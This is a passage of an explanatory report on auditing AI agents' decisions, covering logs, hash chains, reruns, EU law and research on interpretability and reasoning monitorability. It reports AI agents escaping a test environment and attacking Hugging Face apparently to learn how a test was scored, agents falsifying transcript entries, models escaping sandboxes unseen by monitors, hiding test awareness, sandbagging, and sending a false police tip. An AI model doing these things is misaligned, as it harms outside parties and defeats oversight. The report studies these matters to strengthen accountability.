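| Delegated tasks | A request to a second agent to verify the income, and its reply | Nobody can tell where the income figure came from |
| Human approvals | The clerk's name, the time and what was on the screen | Nobody can tell what the clerk agreed to |

A rented model's name is a weak record, because the supplier can change the weights and keep the name. The bank should ask for an identifier that changes whenever the weights do.

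### Putting the steps in order

Many engineers record software operations with OpenTelemetry, an open standard. Each step gets its own number, a start and end time, and the number of the step that started it. A simplified record of the refusal might look like this:

| Step | Started by | Start time | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 10:00:00 | The agent receives the application |
| 2 | 1 | 10:00:03 | It asks a second agent to verify the income |
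| 3 | 1 | 10:00:04 | It queries the customer database |
| 4 | 2 | 10:00:05 | The second agent reads the payslips |
| 5 | 1 | 10:00:09 | The first agent declines the application |

The second column shows that step 4 belongs to the income check. An auditor who had only the times might think that the database query led the agent to read the payslips. The column also helps when two computers' clocks disagree.

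Neither column shows which figures the agent used in step 5. Another standard, PROV from the web standards body W3C, covers this by linking each item to those it was derived from, such as a debt ratio to an income figure. In the lending scenario from *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, where two agents recorded different debt-to-income ratios, the examiner could have used such a link to see whether one ratio replaced the other.

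### Making later edits visible

A bank facing a complaint might be tempted to change its log. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and in a chain, each row's hash also depends on the previous row's hash.

A toy formula shows how this works. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new entry and keep the last two digits. Suppose the log has three entries: a debt ratio of 36 per cent, 1 missed payment, and the code 2 for a refusal. Starting from 0, the hashes are

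0 × 7 + 36 = 36

36 × 7 + 1 = 253, which gives 53

53 × 7 + 2 = 373, which gives 73

Someone later changes the ratio to 46 to make the refusal look justified. The first hash should now be 46, but the log still has 36. To hide the edit, that person has to recompute that hash and every one after it, which changes the last one from 73 to 63.

Real systems use formulas such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls which tools an agent may use, each row contains a sequence number, its own hash and the previous row's hash. A checking program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break.

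Someone who controls the whole log can still rewrite it from the edited row onwards, and the new chain will be consistent. The bank therefore has to regularly deposit the latest hash where it cannot alter it, such as with a regulator. If the deposited hash is 73 and the log now ends in 63, someone has changed the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) puts these deposits on a blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* also notes that a log the operator both writes and guards may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator.

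A hash chain protects an entry only after it is deposited, so if the agent misread the ratio as 46, the chain will preserve that error.

### What a few missing steps do to a record

Suppose the agent takes 200 steps to process an application, and the software has a 99 per cent chance of recording each one. If the failures are independent, the chance of a complete record is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 13 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance of a complete record, the software could lose only about one step in 20,000.

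Whether a record with one gap is good enough depends on what is missing. If a 200-step record of a refusal omits a second query that showed a missed payment was an error, the other 199 steps will give a misleading account of the decision.

Sequence numbers reveal a row that someone removed, but not an event that the software never recorded. The bank can find some unrecorded events by comparing logs from separate systems. For example, if the customer database lists two queries from the agent and the agent's log has only one, the agent's log is missing a query.

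### Why banks would rerun a model instead of storing its activations

A full record would include the activations, but they take up too much space. For a model with 32 layers and a running state of 4,096 numbers, at 2 bytes each, one token needs

32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes

or about 262 kB. An agent that reads and writes 100,000 tokens would produce about 26 GB, roughly 65,000 times as much as the text itself. A bank handling 1,000 such applications a day would need 26 terabytes of storage daily, and this counts only one list of numbers per layer.

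The bank can instead save the text and recompute the activations for the few cases that someone disputes. An auditor can feed the saved text, including the tokens that the model originally generated, through the same weights. The random draws no longer matter because the model doesn't have to write the refusal again. The auditor must also use the saved results of the database queries, because a new query might return something different.

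Small differences can remain because computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. If a computer keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the chip adds numbers.

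These differences hardly affect an analysis of saved text, but they can change the wording if the model generates its answer again. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave one model the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the top-scoring token, and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, two words scored almost equally, and the model picked one in some runs and the other in the rest. When the company fixed the order of additions, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, the fixed order increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

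A reproducible rerun therefore needs the same weights, software and type of chip, the saved random seed, a fixed order of additions and the recorded tool results. The bank can save most of this itself, but no rerun is possible if its supplier has deleted the old weights.

### Proving which model ran

A supplier could charge the bank for an approved model but run a cheaper one, and the log would still contain the approved model's name. An outsider can check which model ran in three ways, which differ in cost and in what the outsider has to trust.

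The simplest way to check a record is to recompute the model's activations. A checker who has the weights runs the recorded text through the model and compares the activations with short fingerprints that the supplier saved when the model generated the text. Because the text already exists, the checker can process all its tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. Ong and colleagues reported in 2025 that their method, TOPLOC, stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and can check an output up to 100 times faster than the model produced it. They tested it on models with around 10 billion weights, but the approach should work for any model that the checker can run.

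Checking a sample is usually enough. If the supplier used the cheaper model for 5 per cent of applications, an auditor who checked 100 at random would have a 99.4 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. But the auditor needs the weights to do the check, and suppliers of closed models rarely share them.

With trusted hardware, she needs only the chip maker's assurance. The chip computes a hash of the software and weights the supplier loaded, then signs it with a key the supplier cannot read. In tests on Nvidia's H100 chip in 2024, Zhu and colleagues found that this protection slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7 per cent, with models of up to 70 billion weights. The guarantee fails if someone extracts the key. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted keys from Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than 1,000 dollars.

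Zero-knowledge proofs let anyone check that a particular set of weights produced an output, without trusting the hardware or seeing the weights. The supplier publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. For each output, it then computes a proof that those weights produced the result from the given input. Computing the proof takes far longer than running the model. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, while an ordinary pass through such a model takes a fraction of a second. DeepSeek-V4 has more than 100 times as many weights.

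Trusted hardware is the most practical of the three for the bank's routine use, and an auditor with access to the weights could check the hardware by recomputing a sample. All three methods establish only that a particular model processed a particular input. They don't show whether the payslip was genuine or why the model declined the application.

### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

Investigators had to piece together a much larger record after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face published on 16 July, describes how the company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 events from its own logs. The analysis produced a timeline in hours instead of the usual days, but Hugging Face still didn't know which model had attacked it.

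OpenAI had records it could have used to stop the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to a test in which agents were leaving messages for one another. They let the test continue. After a second alert on 5 July, they shut down a compromised service and preserved its storage, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the messages were. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

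The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents only by comparing records. On 19 July an unrelated alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

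Finding out what the agents had been trying to do took longer. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

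The agents' written reasoning changed the likely explanation for their behavior. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes an account saying that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the problems and solutions of security tests, which suggests they were looking for answers. METR, which could also read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they seemed mainly to want to know how the test was scored. Written reasoning can leave out real influences, but here the investigators could compare it with what hundreds of agents did and wrote to one another.

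Several things stayed uncertain:

- **Order of events.** The transcripts had no times for individual actions. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved exact times.
- **Completeness.** METR believes it had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board, yet most transcripts lacked some of their agent's activity. This is the 200-step problem on a larger scale.
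- **Authenticity.** Over 7 per cent of transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, all in small and obvious experiments. METR found no sign that agents had altered the logs afterwards, but could not rule it out. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained the access they would have needed to edit it.
- **Analysis.** There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it was also one of the two models involved in the attack.

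The investigators could not rerun the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out tests that could show which instructions or circumstances led to the behaviour. Their work did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to cover whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

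OpenAI has since tested new monitors by replaying the records of the agents' activity. In the replay, the monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI designed the monitors after studying this attack, so they may not catch a different one as early. In the new system, an AI agent investigates suspicious cases and reconstructs the sequence of events, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains. METR's experience suggests that people should check those reconstructions. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

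### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act classifies systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The bank's loan agent would therefore be high-risk, but a system that scored only companies would not fall into this category. Three of the Act's articles deal with records and explanations.

Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This duty falls on providers, the organisations that develop a system or put it on the market under their name. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, and to monitoring the system after its release and in use. For remote biometric identification, logs must include at least the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. The Act sets no such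 minimum for other high-risk uses, such as credit decisions.

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that deployers (the organisations that use them) can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Where relevant, the instructions must explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. They must also describe any capability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output.

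**Article 86** lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit, except for critical infrastructure. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

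Data protection law already requires an explanation of some fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about an Austrian credit check that the person assessed must receive an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough.

Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

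None of the high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it covers only systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk, so a borrower probably cannot rely on it before December 2027 either.

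The Act leaves technical details to standards. European standards bodies have been drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the international project ISO/IEC 24970 deals specifically with logging by AI systems. Providers don't have to follow such standards, but if the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following it meets the requirements the standard covers. Delays in writing the standards were one of the European Commission's reasons for the postponement.

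These articles would not have required OpenAI to keep its transcripts of the July attack, because the Act exempts testing and development before a system goes on the market.

### How much to keep, and who may see it

A log that met all these duties would still not explain the refusal, because the law requires a record of relevant events, not of the computation between them. The entry for human approval also can't prove that the clerk read the file. If she confirmed the refusal four seconds after the case appeared on her screen, that suggests she didn't, but she could also have left the case open for ten minutes without reading it.

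Full logs would help investigators, but the bank's would also contain payslips, debts and perhaps a customer's explanation that illness led to a missed payment. In *aiAuthZ*, the operator can make old contents permanently unreadable without breaking the hash chain, because the chain uses a hash of each entry's contents instead of the contents. The log still shows that each decision was made and what the outcome was. A hash of a short entry can still leak information, since someone could compute the hash of every plausible income and look for a match. Adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing prevents this.

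Analysing logs can also expose their contents. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because these contained real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

Six months can be too short a time to keep logs. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reported in mid-November that independent researchers had recently discovered an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems in May. A company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost the evidence by then. As a compromise, the bank could reasonably keep the short structured record for years and delete the full text after several months, unless a complaint or an alert gives it a reason to wait.

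Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. OpenAI gave METR access voluntarily, but it let METR publish at most 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning and could remove other non-public information. METR says that its report discloses any other removal that mattered to its conclusions. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI denies the researchers' allegations and says that they broke its rules on sensitive information.

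Outsiders also cannot ask for records of incidents they have never heard of. According to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing but made only 27 public. If companies regularly deposited the latest hash and row number of their logs with a regulator, the regulator could later check whether the records it received were complete and unchanged since the deposit, without having read any of them beforehand.

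## Which research should come first

No existing method fully explains why an AI system refused a loan, and researchers disagree about which method to improve first. Some of this research is cheap, some could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and some will be far less useful if it starts late.

### What the published agendas emphasise

Most research agendas list problems without ranking them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sorts its problems into three groups: improving the methods, applying them to practical goals, and dealing with the social questions the work raises. Korbak and colleagues, whose agenda concerns written reasoning, cite that paper when they say interpretability needs further breakthroughs before developers can rely on it to oversee language models.

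Gao and colleagues name five challenges for language models that are transparent by design. Researchers need an agreed way to measure how interpretable a model is. They also need to find out when readable parts limit what a model can learn, make the designs work with billions of weights, train them more cheaply and reliably, and combine them with the tools for inspecting ordinary networks. The lack of an agreed measure slows work on the other four. Without one, nobody can tell whether a readable design is still readable after a developer enlarges it from 100 million weights to 10 billion.

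Korbak and colleagues also start with measurement. They propose testing how clear a model's written reasoning is, how much the model can do without it, whether changing the text changes the answer, and how often a monitor that reads the text catches misbehaviour. They want tests that separate models that have to write out their reasoning from those that only tend to. This difference matters to a bank because a tendency could disappear when the supplier updates the model.

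For *Loss of Oversight*, AISI's researchers interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways people could lose the ability to oversee AI systems. They rated each by severity and likelihood, where "likely" means a 55 to 75 per cent chance before AI fully automates AI research. They recommend that developers use a variety of existing techniques, track the properties those techniques depend on, preserve those properties by design, and invest in replacements. Jordan Taylor, the first author, also gives a personal list of topics for other researchers. It includes logging, incident response and the ability to reproduce what a model did, which he considers neglected.

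In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security research by importance and tractability (how readily more work would bring progress). Six of the ten most promising areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities. The survey predates GPT-6 Astra, so the specialists could not account for how much less its written reasoning would reveal.

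### Four strategies and their best arguments

Rudin, Gao and colleagues, and Guide Labs favour building transparent models from the start. If the readable parts do the computing, nobody has to build a separate explanation and then check that it matches the model. A bank can already use such a model for decisions based on a few columns of data. For language models, the strategy depends on whether readable designs can catch up with ordinary systems, which are improving quickly.

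Sharkey and colleagues and Anthropic's interpretability team want to learn to interpret ordinary networks. Nearly everyone already uses these networks, and companies can have their models examined without having to sell a weaker product. According to *Loss of Oversight*, developers have begun to use simple interpretability tools, such as probes, in some products, but more advanced tools are not mature enough for broad use where safety depends on them.

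Korbak and colleagues want developers to keep models reasoning in readable text. This already works, and a clerk can read the text without special training. Early evidence suggested it might keep working. OpenAI found that several leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, and called this good news for monitoring. But Astra has more control, and Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers concluded in November 2026 that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

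A fourth group expects internal explanations to stay incomplete and would rely mainly on behavioural tests, monitoring of actions, and records. The history in Schliesser's *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) supports this view, although he does not propose it as a safety strategy. Governments have long depended on offices whose work no minister could follow step by step, and managed this by recruiting specialists and setting up audits and quality control. Banks likewise audit their clerks' decisions without studying their brains. But Schliesser warns that language models will replace some of the steps that people can now check. A bank that used one model to decide loans and another to audit the decisions would lose part of the system that made opaque work acceptable.

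Recent tests have exposed weaknesses in this strategy. AISI had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. Mythos refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

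Tests before release can mislead because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have recognised it. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that experts disagree about whether monitoring a model's actions will be enough to prevent harm, and about how much its behaviour proves in tests that tempt it to misbehave.

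A bank can combine the four strategies, so the dispute is mostly about where to spend additional money. How much a combination helps depends on whether its parts fail together. If two monitors each miss 20 per cent of violations for unrelated reasons, only 4 per cent will get past both. If they miss the same violations, the second monitor adds nothing. Whether the strategies fail together is among the questions Taylor most wants researchers to study, and the answer would show which ones are worth paying for together.

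### Tests with known answers

All four strategies need tests in which the researchers already know the right answer. Without such tests, a team can't tell whether a new tool has found a real influence or just a plausible explanation. AISI says the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

Even a carefully designed measurement can mislead. To find out whether a hint affects a model's answers, OpenAI runs each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. If the hint has no effect, chance will still make it appear to have one in about half of the problems. In one test, monitorability seemed to fall late in training. Guan and colleagues then used some of the runs to select problems where the hint mattered and the rest to calculate the score. For the late stage, too few problems passed the selection to report a result, so the apparent fall was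 mostly noise.

Researchers can create known answers by planting flaws. In December 2025 AISI published the results of an exercise of this kind, which compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. A similar experiment could test tools for explaining loan decisions:

1. A research group makes 20 copies of an open model with 8 billion weights.
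2. It trains ten of them on loan files whose verdicts follow a hidden rule, different for each copy, such as refusing applicants from one district who are self-employed. It trains the other ten on the same files with ordinary verdicts.
3. Auditors who don't know the rules examine all 20 and say which are flawed and why. Half of the auditors can use tools that read activations, and the others can only send prompts and read the outputs.

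This needs very little computing. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so 5,000 files of 1,000 tokens would need

6 × 8 billion × 5 million = 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations

for each copy. An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and would finish in ten minutes. Most of the money would go on the auditors' pay.

An auditor who guessed would classify at least 15 of the 20 copies correctly about 2 per cent of the time. The tools would pass if auditors who had them regularly scored 15 or more and named the right rules, while auditors without them did clearly worse. They would fail if both groups did equally well, or if the auditors with tools kept reporting rules in the ordinary copies. Planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise by accident, so a pass would justify harder tests but not relying on the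 tools in a bank.

### Weights and logs for outsiders

Outside researchers also need access to the systems they check, as Anthropic's blind test with a hidden objective suggested. Access to the leading models is growing but still depends on the developers. The Stack reports that OpenAI's documentation for Astra included an independent review by AISI. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI is also letting some outside experts work within the company as embedded evaluators.

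A trial would show whether a developer's records are good enough. An outside team picks 100 agent runs at random from the past year and asks for the saved text, the tool results and the exact weights. It then feeds the text through the model and compares the activations with fingerprints saved during the original runs. If at least 95 runs match and have complete tool results, an investigator could rely on the archive. A developer that has deleted old weights or can't find many of the tool results would have the same trouble after a real incident.

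Rerunning 100 texts of 100,000 tokens each through a model that uses 49 billion weights per token, as DeepSeek-V4 does, takes roughly 10¹⁸ operations. A single H100 could do this arithmetic in about 40 minutes, although the model needs many chips to hold its weights. The main obstacles are permission, confidentiality and record-keeping, so this trial could start before any of the expensive research.

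### Architecture choices that will not wait

Research on written reasoning will be less useful the longer it is delayed, because developers are choosing the architectures of their next models now. If a company builds several generations of software and products around a design that needs little text, switching back will be expensive, even if a later study shows that the design was a mistake.

Silent reasoning has improved faster than researchers expected. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test of Astra on the broad set of tasks behind Redwood Research's earlier forecast. It estimates how long a task would take a person if Astra could do it half the time without writing any reasoning. The estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the set. Even 8 minutes is more than the 7 minutes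 that the median forecast gave for 2028. AISI's similar figure came only from mathematics problems, so this result makes it less likely that the improvement is confined to mathematics.

According to Инк, AISI also warned the UK prime minister in a letter on 30 November that automated AI research could speed up progress considerably in 2027. AISI wrote that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, so outsiders may learn about a design change long after the company has come to depend on it. AISI says it doesn't know when or by how much progress will accelerate, and that shortages of computing power or data could slow it.

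The most urgent experiment is a comparison of looped models. A research group could train four models with 3 billion weights each on a trillion tokens, identical except that they run their layers once, twice, four times or eight times. The one without loops needs

6 × 3 billion × 1 trillion = 1.8 × 10²² operations

or about 12,500 hours on one H100. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, that is about $31,000. The four models together need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 times as much, or about $470,000, plus the cost of teaching them to reason.

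The group would then compare the models' monitorability scores at equal levels of ability. If the score fell only from 0.72 to 0.70 with eight loops, a ban on looping would deprive developers of a useful technique for little benefit. A fall to 0.40 would show that looping removes much of the evidence that a monitor needs. Small models may not behave like Astra, so developers would have to repeat the comparison on the larger models that only they can train.

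Another experiment could resolve a conflict between two OpenAI studies. The earlier study found that models' control over their written reasoning fell quickly with more training after the initial stage. The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase that control. The studies used different models, so both results could be right. A clearer test would train copies of one model, varying only the amount and type of reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues ask for research of this kind.

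Developers can take some precautions before these results arrive. *Loss of Oversight* recommends keeping the most informative and fragile signals out of training, so they remain an independent check. Korbak and colleagues suggest that if monitorability falls during training, a developer might return to an earlier version of the model, which requires having saved one. Long tasks may also leave more time for research, because AISI found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

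### Matched models and sparse training

Two kinds of research on transparent design need much more computing, but a university with a good grant could afford the cheaper one. It would extend Guide Labs' comparison of matched models with and without a concept layer, which covered only small models.

An independent group could train both designs at 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on 1.5 trillion tokens, the amount of text that Guide Labs labelled. The largest ordinary model would need 7.2 × 10²² operations, or about $125,000 at the same price. Training all three sizes in both designs, each from two random starting points, would cost about $750,000. The second starting point would show how much two models differ by chance, and whether each concept gets the same share of the credit for the same decision each time.

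The group should set its standard for success before training starts. For example, the concept layer would succeed if larger models that included it needed at most 20 per cent more computing to match the ordinary ones, and if clerks who saw the named concepts predicted new verdicts better than clerks who didn't. It would count against the design if the gap between the two kinds of model widened with size, or if clerks learned nothing from the concepts, however small the loss in performance.

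Fully sparse training would cost far more. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. A sparse model of that ability could take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, which would cost $55 million to $550 million at the same price for computation. Better data and training methods since 2020 should lower the cost, but no one has shown by how much for sparse models.

Funding faster software and special chips now would be premature. A sensible next step is to train a sparse model with 500 million nonzero weights, about ten times as many as researchers have kept readable. They should pick the tasks before training, so they can't choose easy ones afterwards, and test whether the circuits still work when other parts of the network receive values from unrelated text. If the circuits stay about as small as in current sparse models, the software and chips would be worth funding. If the circuits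 grow in proportion to the model, better hardware would only produce a larger unreadable network. The hardware work should have its own target, such as reducing the extra computation to a factor of ten.

### Who would pay

The looping comparison and the matched models would together require about $1.2 million of computing, three times the value of the credits that OpenAI gave METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack. A public research agency could afford that and would have good reason to pay, because every bank and regulator could use the results. A company would have less reason, since it would share the benefit with its competitors. Public funding would also improve the evidence. AISI concedes that many of the statistics in its letter come from the developers' own assessments.

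Using a readable design costs more than studying one. A developer that accepts a slower or weaker model to keep its text readable may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. It could recover that revenue only if customers valued being able to check the model, and they currently have no common score for comparing suppliers.

In *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, Galetti (2026) suspects a worse incentive: a company that can't see what its model is reasoning about has less to disclose, so its share price is safer. He admits he is speculating about the motives of OpenAI's leaders, and OpenAI published the figures showing that Astra is harder to monitor. But the incentive could affect any company that has to report what it finds and can decide how hard to look. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) adds that models may become safer and harder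 to monitor at the same time. A developer could therefore cite better behaviour in tests as a reason to spend less on monitoring, even though monitoring provides part of the evidence for that behaviour.

### Requiring reports, or requiring readable reasoning

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to publish monitorability results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, and to consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If a developer releases a model whose architecture makes its reasoning unreadable, the developer should document why.

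OpenAI has partly done this. According to Guan and colleagues, it will report monitorability for future leading reasoning models as long as chain-of-thought monitorability "remains an important layer" in its safety strategy. It has added results to the system cards of four older models. The condition is a serious weakness because OpenAI could stop reporting when written reasoning becomes uninformative, which is when banks and regulators would most need to know.

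Governments have so far preferred voluntary measures. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute does not want to mandate requirements but hopes the practices it develops with industry could later inform formal standards. In late November the institute was planning to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, including one on monitoring, according to Инк. The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for international agreement that developers should be open about risks and that independent experts should be able to check them. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* also quotes Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, who thinks Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there.

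O'Keefe and Winter take a stricter position in Lawfare, a publication on law and security. They argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that greater capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise a system. They start from the incidents of 2026, which involved other companies as well as OpenAI. In one, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. In another, Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several businesses. If investigators can't find out why an agent did such things, a court or regulator will struggle to decide who should have prevented them.

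In 2025, Korbak and colleagues wrote that it is plausible, though far from clear, that training a model's reasoning directly could make the model much safer while making its written reasoning somewhat less reliable as evidence. A law that forbade any loss of monitorability would rule out such training. They also decline to recommend that developers show users the full reasoning, because embarrassing passages could put pressure on developers to train the text until it looked harmless.

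A fixed minimum score would have further problems. Researchers don't know what score is high enough for a given use, and developers could train their models to do well on the published tests. Companies in countries without the rule could also offer cheaper models. This last objection applies to most safety rules, and it is weaker for banks because their regulators can decide which models they may use for loans.

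These objections count against a rule that freezes today's methods, but much less against mandatory reporting. A reasonable law could require developers to measure what each new model can do without written reasoning and how well monitors catch it. It could also require them to let an outside body repeat the tests with private questions, and to justify any large decline before release. METR suggests these measurements could also help decide how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs.

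Developers could report the perplexity of their base models with almost no extra work. According to thezvi, OpenAI has published this figure for its base models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress. Models with lower perplexity tend to do better without written reasoning, so regulators could take a sharp fall as a sign that the next model may need less of it, months before anyone can test the finished product.
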